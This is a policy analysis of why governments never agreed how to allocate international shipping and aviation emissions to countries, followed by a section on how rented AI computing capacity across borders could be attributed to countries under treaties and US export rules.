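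The gap affects comparisons between options as well as the total. Heitmann and Khalilian divided 610 million tonnes when they allocated by fuel sale, but 870 million when they allocated by flag, owner or operator. A country with 5 per cent of the total would count 30.5 million tonnes in the first case and 43.5 million in the others. Some of the apparent difference between options therefore comes from using different data sources.

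Most estimates for Options 5 and 6 cover regions rather than individual countries. Heitmann and Khalilian summarise a 2009 study by Faber and others that allocated shipping emissions by route, using six months of ship movements in 2006. Europe had the largest share by destination, at 27 per cent, followed by North East Asia at 19 per cent. The shares by departure were similar.

Faber and colleagues used the value of goods imported in 2000 to allocate emissions under a version of Option 6 that assigns them all to the importing country. Compared with a flag rule, this moved emissions from Central America and West Africa, which include the flag states Panama and Liberia, to the United States, western Europe, the Middle East and Japan. But value is a poor guide to shipping emissions, as Brazil's exports to China show. Allocation by value would assign too little to countries that import ore and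 grain, and too much to those that import electronics.

### Countries that gain or lose in every study

Studies using different years and methods agree that allocating shipping emissions by fuel sale gives high totals to countries with large bunkering ports. The Netherlands would have counted 33 million tonnes in 1990 and 45 million in 2015, about four times its 2015 total under allocation by ship owner. Singapore's fuel sales in 2025 correspond to about 179 million tonnes, up from 141 million in 2015.

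A flag rule always moves emissions to the countries with open registers. According to Boston University, it puts the most burden of the five rules in the 2021 study on countries outside the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, and several of the countries affected are small developing states.

Greece and Japan rank near the top whenever researchers allocate emissions by owner or operator, but both would receive much less under allocation by fuel sale. The 2021 study's operator-based figure for Denmark, 39 million tonnes for 2015, has some independent support because it equals the Danish Energy Agency's figure for 2022. The exact match is partly luck, since the two figures cover slightly different gases and fuel.

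The ranking of countries by ship ownership can change quickly. Chinese owners controlled ships with a capacity of 83 million tonnes in 2007 and 377 million at the start of 2026. Germany ranked first by owner in Heitmann and Khalilian's results but is no longer among the three largest owning countries. An allocation by owner based on today's fleet would probably assign China considerably more emissions than the 63 million tonnes it had in 2015.

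The evidence for aviation is weaker because most of the figures for individual countries come from van Velzen and Wit's model. Owen and Lee also found, in a 2005 study cited by Faber and colleagues, that Options 3, 5 and 6 give similar results for most countries, although the choice could matter a good deal for some with small allocations. Faber and colleagues add that the results might not stay similar once governments had chosen an option, because airlines could change their behaviour to avoid strict rules.

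Estimates disagree on whether the United Kingdom would be assigned more emissions by airline or by fuel sale. In van Velzen and Wit's results, allocation by airline gives it 24 per cent more than allocation by fuel sale. ICAO estimated that in 1993 British airlines loaded 5 per cent less fuel worldwide than all airlines loaded in the United Kingdom, so allocation by airline would give it slightly less. The difference may arise from dividing emissions among airlines in proportion to tonne-kilometres, which would assign British airlines more than they actually emitted if they flew fuller or more efficient aircraft than the world average.

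## Why governments agreed on none of the options

SBSTA has never narrowed the list of five options it drew up in December 1996. The UNFCCC's chronology of the talks, which runs to November 2025, includes no session at which delegates ruled out any of the five or came close to adopting one. Governments stopped trying to choose among the options rather than rejecting them one by one.

### What governments agreed in Kyoto

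Two texts from the Kyoto conference of December 1997 have shaped the talks since then. The first is Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, under which Annex I Parties "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of emissions from aviation and marine bunker fuels, working through ICAO and IMO. It sets no amount or deadline, although the same countries accepted numerical targets for their national totals for 2008–2012, which averaged 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels.

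The conference also adopted decision 2/CP.3, whose fourth paragraph recalls that Parties should report bunker emissions separately from their national totals and urges SBSTA to work further on "the inclusion of these emissions in the overall greenhouse gas inventories" of Parties.

Governments read this wording in two ways. A country's inventory already includes bunker fuels as a separate entry, outside the national total, so the United States took the paragraph as a request to make that separate reporting more accurate. The European Union, Norway and Switzerland took it as a request to work on allocation. Both readings appear in the UNFCCC's *International Transportation* (1999), a collection of governments' views.

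### Seven submissions in 1999

The collection contains seven submissions, all from Annex I Parties. Finland wrote for the EU.

| Submission | Position on allocation in 1999 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Agree on one option by 2005, or keep Option 1 if ICAO and IMO make demonstrable progress |
| Switzerland | Aim for a decision at the conference in 2000 |
| Norway | Include the emissions in later commitments; too early to choose an option |
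| Japan | Do not prejudge the work of ICAO and IMO; hold expert meetings on open questions |
| Australia | Agree on a policy framework first, then on allocation |
| New Zealand | Too early; national governments have few ways to influence these emissions |
| United States | Wait for proposals from ICAO and IMO |

The EU called its proposal a twin-track approach. On the first track, the emissions would stay outside national totals, and ICAO and IMO would decide on measures to limit them, ICAO at its 2001 assembly and IMO before 2005. On the second, SBSTA would compare Options 3 to 6 so that governments could agree on one by 2005, in time for negotiations on post-2012 targets. The EU thought that including the emissions in national inventories might strengthen the incentive to act internationally, so the second track also put pressure on the two agencies.

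The EU had a reason to hurry because it calculated that projected aviation growth from 1992 to 2010 would warm the climate as much as a 4.6 per cent rise in Annex I emissions from their 1990 level. International flights would cause about half of that warming, enough to cancel up to half of the emissions cut agreed in Kyoto.

But the EU itself had not settled on an option. In December 2002, Denmark, then holding the EU presidency, asked the other members and the European Commission for their preferences. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reported replies from the Commission and six of the 15 member states. The Commission preferred to allocate aviation emissions by where the fuel was sold and shipping emissions by the ship's route. Spain's first choice for aviation was to allocate emissions to the airline's country. Austria preferred to cap the emissions of each airline and shipping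 company and allocate none to countries. Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom could not yet rank the options.

The United States distinguished allocating emissions for reporting from allocating them for compliance with targets. It considered the first already in place, because countries reported bunker emissions by fuel sale. It argued that the Parties had settled the second in Kyoto, when they left these emissions out of national totals and turned to ICAO and IMO. Governments could return to allocation for compliance for the second commitment period, once they knew what the agencies proposed. The United States saw some potential for harm in discussing it before then.

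Norway reviewed all eight options and leaned towards Option 5, with emissions shared between the countries of departure and arrival, because this seemed to fit the polluter-pays principle and avoid distorting competition. It wanted no further work on Option 4 because ownership and registration could move quickly between countries. It also lacked accurate fuel data for its own fleet, most of which sailed under foreign flags. Norway had one of the world's largest fleets by ownership, so one version of Option 4 would have allocated it a large share of shipping emissions, although Norway did not give this as a reason.

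### Work on data, 1999 to 2004

For the next five years, SBSTA worked mainly on methods. It had noted in 1999 that Annex I Parties' data on bunker fuels were often incomplete and inconsistent. Only 15 of these countries had replied to a questionnaire from the secretariat. Canada seemed to define international aviation fuel as fuel sold to foreign-registered aircraft. The United States pointed out that this definition would make every Air Canada flight in the world domestic.

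The questionnaire also asked which option best fitted each country's data. According to Norway, more than half of the 15 countries chose Option 3. A consultant's draft report on the replies also compared the options, and Australia and the United States asked the secretariat to delete the comparison.

According to the UNFCCC, the IPCC then published good practice guidance in 2000 that included methods for bunker fuels, and experts met in Montreal and London in early 2003. In December 2003, SBSTA asked ICAO to encourage the developers of two computer models of aircraft emissions, AERO2K and SAGE, to finish them soon, because further work on decision 2/CP.3 needed reliable data. Experts met again in April 2004.

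In early 2005, SBSTA was due to return to the inventory questions that decision 2/CP.3 had raised. Only the EU sent a submission, which is in the UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to emissions from fuel used for international aviation* (2005). The EU had once set 2005 as the deadline for agreeing on an option, but it now asked only for a paper, an expert meeting or a workshop on the data that each option would need. It stressed that this work was technical and should not predetermine any future climate regime.

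### The failure in Bonn in 2005

SBSTA met in Bonn in May 2005. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–27 May 2005* (2005) describes how the EU asked for a workshop and the United States questioned the need for one. They compromised on a text with three main elements:

- Separating domestic from international fuel was difficult, and the data were limited.
- The secretariat would hold a workshop in early 2007 on inventory issues, such as the quality of reporting, if money was available.
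- SBSTA would not take up the subject again until May 2007.

Although the text would not have committed anyone to allocation, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and several other oil-exporting developing countries objected to any follow-up process, saying that the subject took SBSTA's limited time away from issues that mattered more to developing countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 19 May 2005* (2005) records that Saudi Arabia had also questioned the secretariat's background paper on the opening day because it referred to countries outside Annex I, which had no duty to report on bunker fuels.

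In the closing session, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Russia, Japan, Norway, Argentina, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) and others supported the compromise. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Oman, Iran and Libya did not. India opposed the paragraph on the workshop, citing cuts to the UNFCCC's budget and work already under way in ICAO. China is on neither of the Bulletin's lists.

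SBSTA then adopted a two-sentence conclusion that it had not finished and would continue at its next session. According to the UNFCCC's report of the meeting, the EU said afterwards that the earlier draft would be a good basis for that session.

Small island states wanted action on these emissions, but some of them ran shipping registries or owned airlines that it might harm. AOSIS (2005), a report to its members by the delegation of Tuvalu, called the subject "a very thorny issue" for this reason. It blamed the OPEC countries for blocking the text, "with a little help from India". Tuvalu thought a scheme could cut the emissions without harming the members with registries or airlines, and proposed a group to work one out.

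### From reports to postponements

Parties did not finish the item at the next session, in Montreal, either. The UNFCCC reported that when the chairman consulted Parties in November 2006, they could not agree even on how SBSTA should discuss the subject. Its report for December 2007 has almost the same wording.

In June 2008, delegates found wording they could all accept, in which SBSTA noted the information from ICAO and IMO and invited more. SBSTA did this at 20 sessions in a row. The table summarises the outcomes since 2005, based on the UNFCCC's chronology and its later report on Bonn.

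| SBSTA sessions | Period | Outcome on bunker fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 27 | May 2005 to December 2007 | No agreement on substance |
| 28 to 47 | June 2008 to November 2017 | Noted reports from ICAO and IMO |
| 48 to 51 | May 2018 to December 2019 | No agreed conclusions |
| 52 to 55 | Up to November 2021 | Postponed |
| 56 and 57 | 2022 | Agreed to continue |
| 58 and 59 | 2023 | Could not conclude |
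| 60 to 64 | June 2024 to June 2026 | Agreed to continue |

Governments that "agreed to continue" discussing the item may have discussed it very little. At the Belém conference in November 2025, the SBSTA chairman tried to close the item without discussion, but China asked for a meeting. The meeting lasted 50 minutes, according to the *COP30 aviation report* (2025) from ATAG, an aviation industry group that favours working through ICAO. Only China asked questions about aviation, and ATAG found them constructive. Paraguay, the Arab Group, Saudi Arabia, the EU and Australia spoke about IMO, whose members had just adjourned the vote on their Net-Zero Framework.

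In Bonn in June 2026, delegates from Bhutan and Austria led the informal consultations. The conclusion in the UNFCCC's report is again two sentences long: SBSTA continued considering the matter and agreed to keep doing so at its next session, in Antalya in November.

*COP 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks* (Kung, 2026) lists the main issues still unresolved after SBSTA closed in Antalya late on 14 November. Bunker fuels are not among them, so delegates probably postponed the item again without much argument. The conference ended on 22 November without an overarching political agreement (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

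The common explanations for this record are poor data, unequal burdens, the special position of developing countries, the handover to ICAO and IMO, and the consensus rule. The handover seems to explain the most, because it gave governments with targets a reason not to pursue allocation. The position of developing countries and the consensus rule help explain why SBSTA could not agree even on smaller steps.

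### Poor data

In 1999, poor data were a good reason to wait. The EU accepted an estimate that countries would need three to five years to set up reporting systems for Options 4, 5 and 6. In 2005 it repeated the same estimate, which suggests that few countries had started.

Data was not the main obstacle, since governments could have chosen Option 3, which needed only fuel sales figures that most countries already had. Option 1 was harder to apply in one respect because, unlike Option 3, it depended on separating domestic from international journeys. The EU pointed out in 2005 that making this split under the IPCC guidelines of the time required knowing where passengers and cargo got on and off at intermediate stops, and this information was generally not available.

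Better data should also have made agreement easier, but SBSTA has come no closer to choosing an option. By 2005, Europe's air traffic control authority had a database of the aircraft type and actual route of flights since 1996. Since then, ship tracking, IMO's fuel database and airlines' reports under CORSIA have made Options 4 and 5 far more practical. Only Option 6 still lacks much of the data it needs.

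The 2005 dispute is further evidence against this explanation. The oil exporters blocked a workshop on improving the data, which a government worried mainly about data should have welcomed.

### Unequal burdens

The options would have affected countries very differently, and some governments' preferences matched their interests. Spain's first choice for aviation, allocation by airline, would have assigned it about 30 per cent less than allocation by fuel sale. The Netherlands, whose national total would have risen by almost a quarter under Option 3, did not rank the options in 2002.

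For a country with a percentage target, the burden of allocation depends on both the size and growth rate of its bunker emissions, because allocation would also raise the base-year emissions from which the target is calculated. Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes without bunker fuels and must cut their total by 5 per cent. Bunker emissions grow by half in both.

| Million tonnes of CO2 | Country with a large port | Country with a small port |
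|---|---|---|
| Bunker emissions, base year | 20 | 2 |
| Base-year total with bunker fuels | 120 | 102 |
| Limit after a 5 per cent cut | 114 | 96.9 |
| Bunker emissions, target year | 30 | 3 |
| Left for all other emissions | 84 | 93.9 |
| Cut needed in other emissions | 16% | 6.1% |

Governments could have corrected for this by adjusting the targets. If the country with the large port had a limit of 125 million tonnes, about 4 per cent above its base year, it would again have to cut its other emissions by only 5 per cent. The EU wrote in 1999 that future commitments would have to take such changes into account. This would have been difficult because every country would have had a reason to forecast high growth, but governments could have tried it when they negotiated new targets for the period after 2012. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target and can allow for bunker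 emissions in advance. Neither the post-2012 negotiations nor the Paris Agreement brought SBSTA closer to allocating these emissions.

Option 2 adds the same percentage to every country's total, but SBSTA dropped it in 1996. If equal burdens had been the main concern, it should also have done better.

This explanation fits the opponents of 2005 even less well. The six oil exporters and India had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol, so allocation would not have made any target harder for them to meet. They may have feared that allocation would lead to targets later, or that limits on ship and aircraft fuel would reduce demand for oil. Both concerns would apply to almost any measure, however fairly it divided the emissions.

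Unequal burdens probably explain why no option gained a strong group of supporters, even within the EU, but they do not explain why SBSTA could not agree to hold a workshop.

### Developing countries and equal treatment

Under the UNFCCC, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that industrialised countries should take the lead. ICAO and IMO generally apply the same rules to all aircraft or ships, whatever their nationality. Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol did not reconcile these two principles. It gave only Annex I Parties the duty to limit or reduce emissions from international aviation and shipping, but required them to do so through ICAO and IMO.

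If only ships registered in Annex I countries had to pay for their emissions, owners could avoid paying by registering their ships elsewhere, which is a practical reason to treat all ships equally. But if all ships pay, companies in developing countries share a duty that the Kyoto Protocol gave to industrialised countries.

Saudi Arabia's 2005 complaint about the secretariat's paper fits this explanation. New Zealand and Switzerland, by contrast, had written in 1999 that the issue affected or concerned all Parties. The options raised the same problem, because allocating by fuel sale or by route would have assigned more than a third of aviation emissions to countries outside Annex I.

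This was probably not the main cause, because developing countries took different sides in 2005. Argentina, Mexico, South Korea and the small island states supported the compromise. If this had been the main cause, developing countries might also have pressed for Option 4, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency thought could be fairer to them in aviation, but none of them sent a submission in 1999 or for the Bonn session in 2005.

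The dispute continued after 2015, even though the Paris Agreement asks every country to set a target. From 2018, delegates could no longer agree even to note the agencies' reports. The UNFCCC's chronology gives no reason, but a plausible one is that the reports had become more controversial. ICAO had adopted CORSIA in 2016, and IMO adopted its first climate strategy in April 2018, weeks before the first of the failed sessions. Welcoming a report could now look like approving rules for companies from all countries.

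### The handover to ICAO and IMO

In 1999, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States named ICAO and IMO as the bodies that should act, and India used ICAO's work as an argument against the workshop in 2005. This arrangement was attractive to Annex I governments because they could say that work on the emissions was under way while their own targets stayed the same.

Governments noted the agencies' reports at 20 sessions, as one would expect if they had handed the subject over to the agencies. ICAO still reports, and its *Submission by the International Civil Aviation Organization* (2026) for the Bonn session describes ICAO and its 193 member states as exercising "continuous leadership" on aviation's environmental issues.

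However, the EU had offered to accept Option 1 only if the agencies made demonstrable progress. Neither had adopted a binding measure to limit these emissions by 2005, so governments should have returned to allocation. The EU asked for a workshop instead. Allocation does not seem to have returned in Belém either, a month after the IMO vote collapsed. Speakers there discussed IMO's difficulties, and ATAG's account mentions no call for allocation. Governments seem to treat failure in the agencies as a reason to try again there.

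Acting without an agreement has not been easy either. In 2012, the EU included foreign airlines' flights to and from Europe in its emissions trading system. China, India, the United States and others strongly resisted, and the EU soon limited the scheme to flights within Europe. According to ATAG, the dispute also used to come up in the UN climate talks, as part of the debate on unilateral trade measures.

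The 1997 handover to ICAO and IMO helps to explain why the failure to agree on allocation lasted. A government that wanted to reopen the question had to argue that the agencies had failed, and the agencies' members were largely the same governments. The handover does not fully explain the failure, because the governments that made it had already failed to agree.

### The consensus rule

The Parties to the UNFCCC have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide matters of substance by consensus. A few determined objectors can therefore block a text that most governments support.

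This happened in 2005, when only six countries opposed the compromise as a whole and the EU alone had 25 members. Under majority voting, SBSTA would almost certainly have held its workshop.

Majority voting would probably not have produced an allocation rule. In 1999, four of the seven submissions argued for waiting and the other three did not agree on an option, so there was no common proposal to vote on. Voting also does not guarantee a result. IMO's members approved the Net-Zero Framework by a large majority and then put off its adoption. Requiring consensus does not prevent difficult agreements when enough governments want them, since governments adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement by consensus.

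Rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure helps explain why the subject stays on the agenda without progress. Under this rule, an unfinished item automatically goes on the agenda of the next session. An objector can block a conclusion, but the subject comes back six months or a year later. A short agreement to continue also brings it back, and avoids an argument.

Governments have also failed to agree on subjects other than bunker fuels. In June 2026, delegates on many agenda items could not agree to forward any document recording their progress, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that Parties at Antalya reached no consensus on the agenda item about decision-making in the UNFCCC process itself, and that the item will return at the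 next conference under rule 16.

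## Who takes part in renting compute across borders, and what is recorded

No treaty limits how much AI computing capacity a country may have, so governments have never had to agree on which country should count a rented chip. They would need a rule if they capped national capacity or declared it to one another. For example, a treaty might allow each country the equivalent of 1 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. A country with 900,000 on its territory, whose companies rent another 300,000 abroad, would be within the limit if the treaty counted chips where they are located, but above it if the treaty counted them where the customer is based.

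### What existing proposals assume

Proposals for such agreements are more detailed on how to find chips than on which country's total should include them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. The definition concerns only the hardware, so the host country would probably declare a cluster, whoever rented it.

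*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to check that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude computers that are too weak for such a run, then verify what the others are used for. The proposal defines a data centre as the physical space that houses the chips and its operator as whoever is responsible for it, and leaves the institutional details aside. This works for inspection, because inspectors have to go where the chips are, but it doesn't settle which country's total the chips count towards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, cites data on chip owners and data-centre sites.

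US export controls have come closer to national limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted advanced chips by destination, volume and end user (Jones Day, *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), with an exemption for sales to 18 allies and partners (Infosecurity Magazine, *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*). The government never enforced it. A January 2026 rule caps an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register). A chip shipped to Malaysia and rented to a Chinese customer would apparently not count toward that limit.

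In November 2026 the US government added a rule that depends on where the tenant's parent company has its headquarters, so US law already contains two different tests for whose chip it is.

### The parties to a rental

A rented chip can have ties to as many countries as a chartered ship. Up to eight kinds of party are involved:

- The chip maker designs and sells the chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and another company may build it into a server.
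- The chip owner may be a technology company, or a separate company that investors set up to finance the hardware.
- The data-centre operator runs the building, with its power and cooling.
- The cloud provider sells access to the chips, which it may own or rent.
- A reseller rents capacity from one company and rents it out to another.
- The tenant uses the chips to train or run AI models.
- The tenant's parent company controls the tenant, often from another country.
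- The end users are the people and businesses that use the tenant's models, and they can be almost anywhere.

One company can have several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, owns them, rents some to other companies and uses others for its own models and products.

Financing can make the owner hard to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from an American research group, notes that outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centres, often through a joint venture or a company created for the purpose. Outside investors will also partly own Meta's planned Hyperion site. A data centre can also be collateral for a loan, so a lender in a third country might take over the chips if the owner defaults.

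Resale makes it harder to identify the tenant. Microsoft rents some capacity from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, and rents it to its own customers. The neocloud's records would show Microsoft as the customer, although the company that uses the chips may be somewhere else.

Large tenants often own very few chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI mainly uses capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly uses capacity from Amazon and Google. Both have reportedly been interested in investing in their own capacity.

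### Chips in Jakarta and Abu Dhabi

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat was renting 32 server racks in Jakarta to INF Tech, an AI company based in Shanghai. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips made by the American company Nvidia. Indosat bought the racks for roughly 100 million dollars from Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. At the time, INF Tech needed no export licence to rent the chips.

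The second arrangement is much larger and serves an American company. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. One gigawatt could therefore run about 710,000 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips with more total computing power. By comparison, Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

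Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. Together with those in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, they total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for Europe by 2031. Developers may not build all of the announced projects, and a site's announced power does not show how much of it foreign tenants will use.

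Cheap electricity is only part of the reason for choosing a host country. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing services among 85 countries for the World Bank. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent. Modest differences in regulation, financing or trust can cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A treaty that made one host country slightly less attractive might therefore send new data centres elsewhere.

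### US law on remote access

Until November 2026, US law treated buying a chip and renting one differently. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, confirmed that the requirement also covers these companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

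But the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore rent chips that nobody could sell it without a licence.

To try to close this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the government restrict remote access to controlled chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief, supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July (Freshfields'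 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026)).

The administration then acted without waiting for the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. The bureau decides applications case by case.

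The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and about 758 H100s would reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about three times the threshold even if each only matched an H100, and Blackwell chips are faster.

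Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a single unit. An operator that provides Chinese companies with 500 H100s at each of two linked sites needs a licence, although neither site is over the threshold by itself.

If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator also needs a licence at that point. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

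Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on. Chips for American companies are exempt if the companies file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, so host governments have a reason to check who the data centres' tenants are.

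The rule's legal basis may be disputed. When senators introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) published a statement that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for this kind of access. The new rule avoids this limit by licensing the supply and use of the chips instead of the rental. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier rentals "contestable".

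US law on customer identification is weaker. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but it seems never to have finalised the proposal. The present duties cover controlled chips, not cloud services in general. Under the November rule, data centres are expected to investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns any part of them. The January 2026 rule on exports to China requires the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

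### What is recorded, and which governments can see it

A rental leaves many records, but different companies and authorities hold them.

| Record | Who keeps it | Government that can see it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Exporter, licensing agency | The exporting country's | Chips that needed no licence |
| Shipment records | Carriers, customs authorities | The exporting and importing countries' | What happens after delivery |
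| Power connections | Grid operator, data centre | The host country's | Which chips use the power, and for whom |
| Ownership filings | Company registers, stock exchanges | Any, if the register is public | Tenants, and often the final owners |
| Customer identification | Cloud provider, reseller | The provider's, if its law requires disclosure | The customers of a reseller |
| Bills | Provider, tenant | Tax authorities on either side, usually on request | What the chips were used for |
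| Usage logs | Operator, provider, tenant | None routinely | Who benefits from the work |

The exporting country has the best information on where chips first go. For most advanced chips, this is the United States, whose export rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. The host country may know less than the United States about the chips on its territory unless it requires its own declarations.

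Shipment records can be unreliable. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but countries' trade statistics also disagree for ordinary reasons. Even accurate shipment records would not show a rental, because the chips stay in the host country.

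Power connections are hard to hide at a large site. A 1-gigawatt cluster needs as much electricity as a large city, and the host country's grid operator has to plan for it years ahead. Small clusters are much harder to detect from their power use. The 758 H100s at the threshold of the US rule need only about 1 megawatt, including cooling and other overheads, and the 16 in the proposed treaty need about 22 kilowatts. A power connection also gives only an upper limit on computing capacity, since the operator may not use all the available power, and some chips do much more work per watt than others.

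Of the records in the table, only customer records regularly link chips in one country to a tenant in another. But each seller usually knows only its direct customer. If a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them to a local subsidiary of a Chinese company, the data centre's bills go to Singapore. To find the parent company, an investigator would need the reseller's records and the subsidiary's ownership filings, possibly from two more countries.

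Usage logs can show when the chips were busy, and sometimes what kind of work they did. A treaty might depend on these logs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes "chip-use verification", methods that help inspectors tell permitted activities from prohibited ones. Tenants will probably resist giving foreign inspectors these logs, since they could reveal how the tenants train their models.

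A company could try to conceal a rental by misdescribing the customer or leaving capacity out of its declarations. This would be easiest if governments relied on a single kind of record. If they compared records of shipments, power use and payments, the company would have to falsify several records held by different organisations. Governments would first have to agree to share these records, and much of the information is commercially sensitive.

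### Estimates by host country and by owner

In public estimates, the United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, but the estimates measure different things. The next table compares some of them. The estimates since 2022 come from Epoch AI, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

| What the estimate counts | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
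| Performance of AI clusters by host country, May 2025 | About 75 | 15 |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72 | About 10 |
| Number of AI chips | Not given | About 18 |
| Power of AI chips by owner | Not given | About 11 |
| Computing power owned by five large American companies, end of 2025 | 71 | Not applicable |

China has a much higher share of chips than of computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. The two figures imply that the average Chinese chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore be stricter for China than one that capped computing power.

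The first row gives Epoch AI's estimate by host country. Such estimates depend on finding individual sites, and many are missing. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, three of them in China. Together, the sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the AI computing power in use worldwide. The list therefore leaves out nearly three quarters of the total, and could understate the computing power of a country with many medium-sized data centres.

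These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, compared with Stanford HAI's 17.1 million. The two may be consistent, because Stanford HAI found that capacity was growing 3.3-fold each year, and at that rate the lower figure would reach the higher one in about ten months. A treaty that capped capacity would need a fixed date for the count, since a declaration could be badly out of date within a year.

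The estimates of computing power acquired since 2022 come mainly from customs records and rely on almost all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan. The American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It is unclear from the news report whether chips that an American company installs in Malaysia count as American or Malaysian in these figures. For a treaty, which country the chips are counted under could matter more than an error of a few percentage points.

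Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each owner has by converting chip makers' revenue into numbers of chips and dividing these among buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among individual companies. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so 1 million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

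Epoch AI counts rented capacity towards the cloud company that provides it, not the tenant. By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The count leaves out smuggled chips, and a significant minority of the total belongs to "Other" owners that Epoch AI does not identify.

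Epoch AI runs its model many times with different assumptions about total sales and each buyer's share. It reports the middle result and a range that contains 90 per cent of the results. The range covers uncertainty about how many chips a company bought, but not the choice of whom to treat as the owner when a company shares a data centre with investors.

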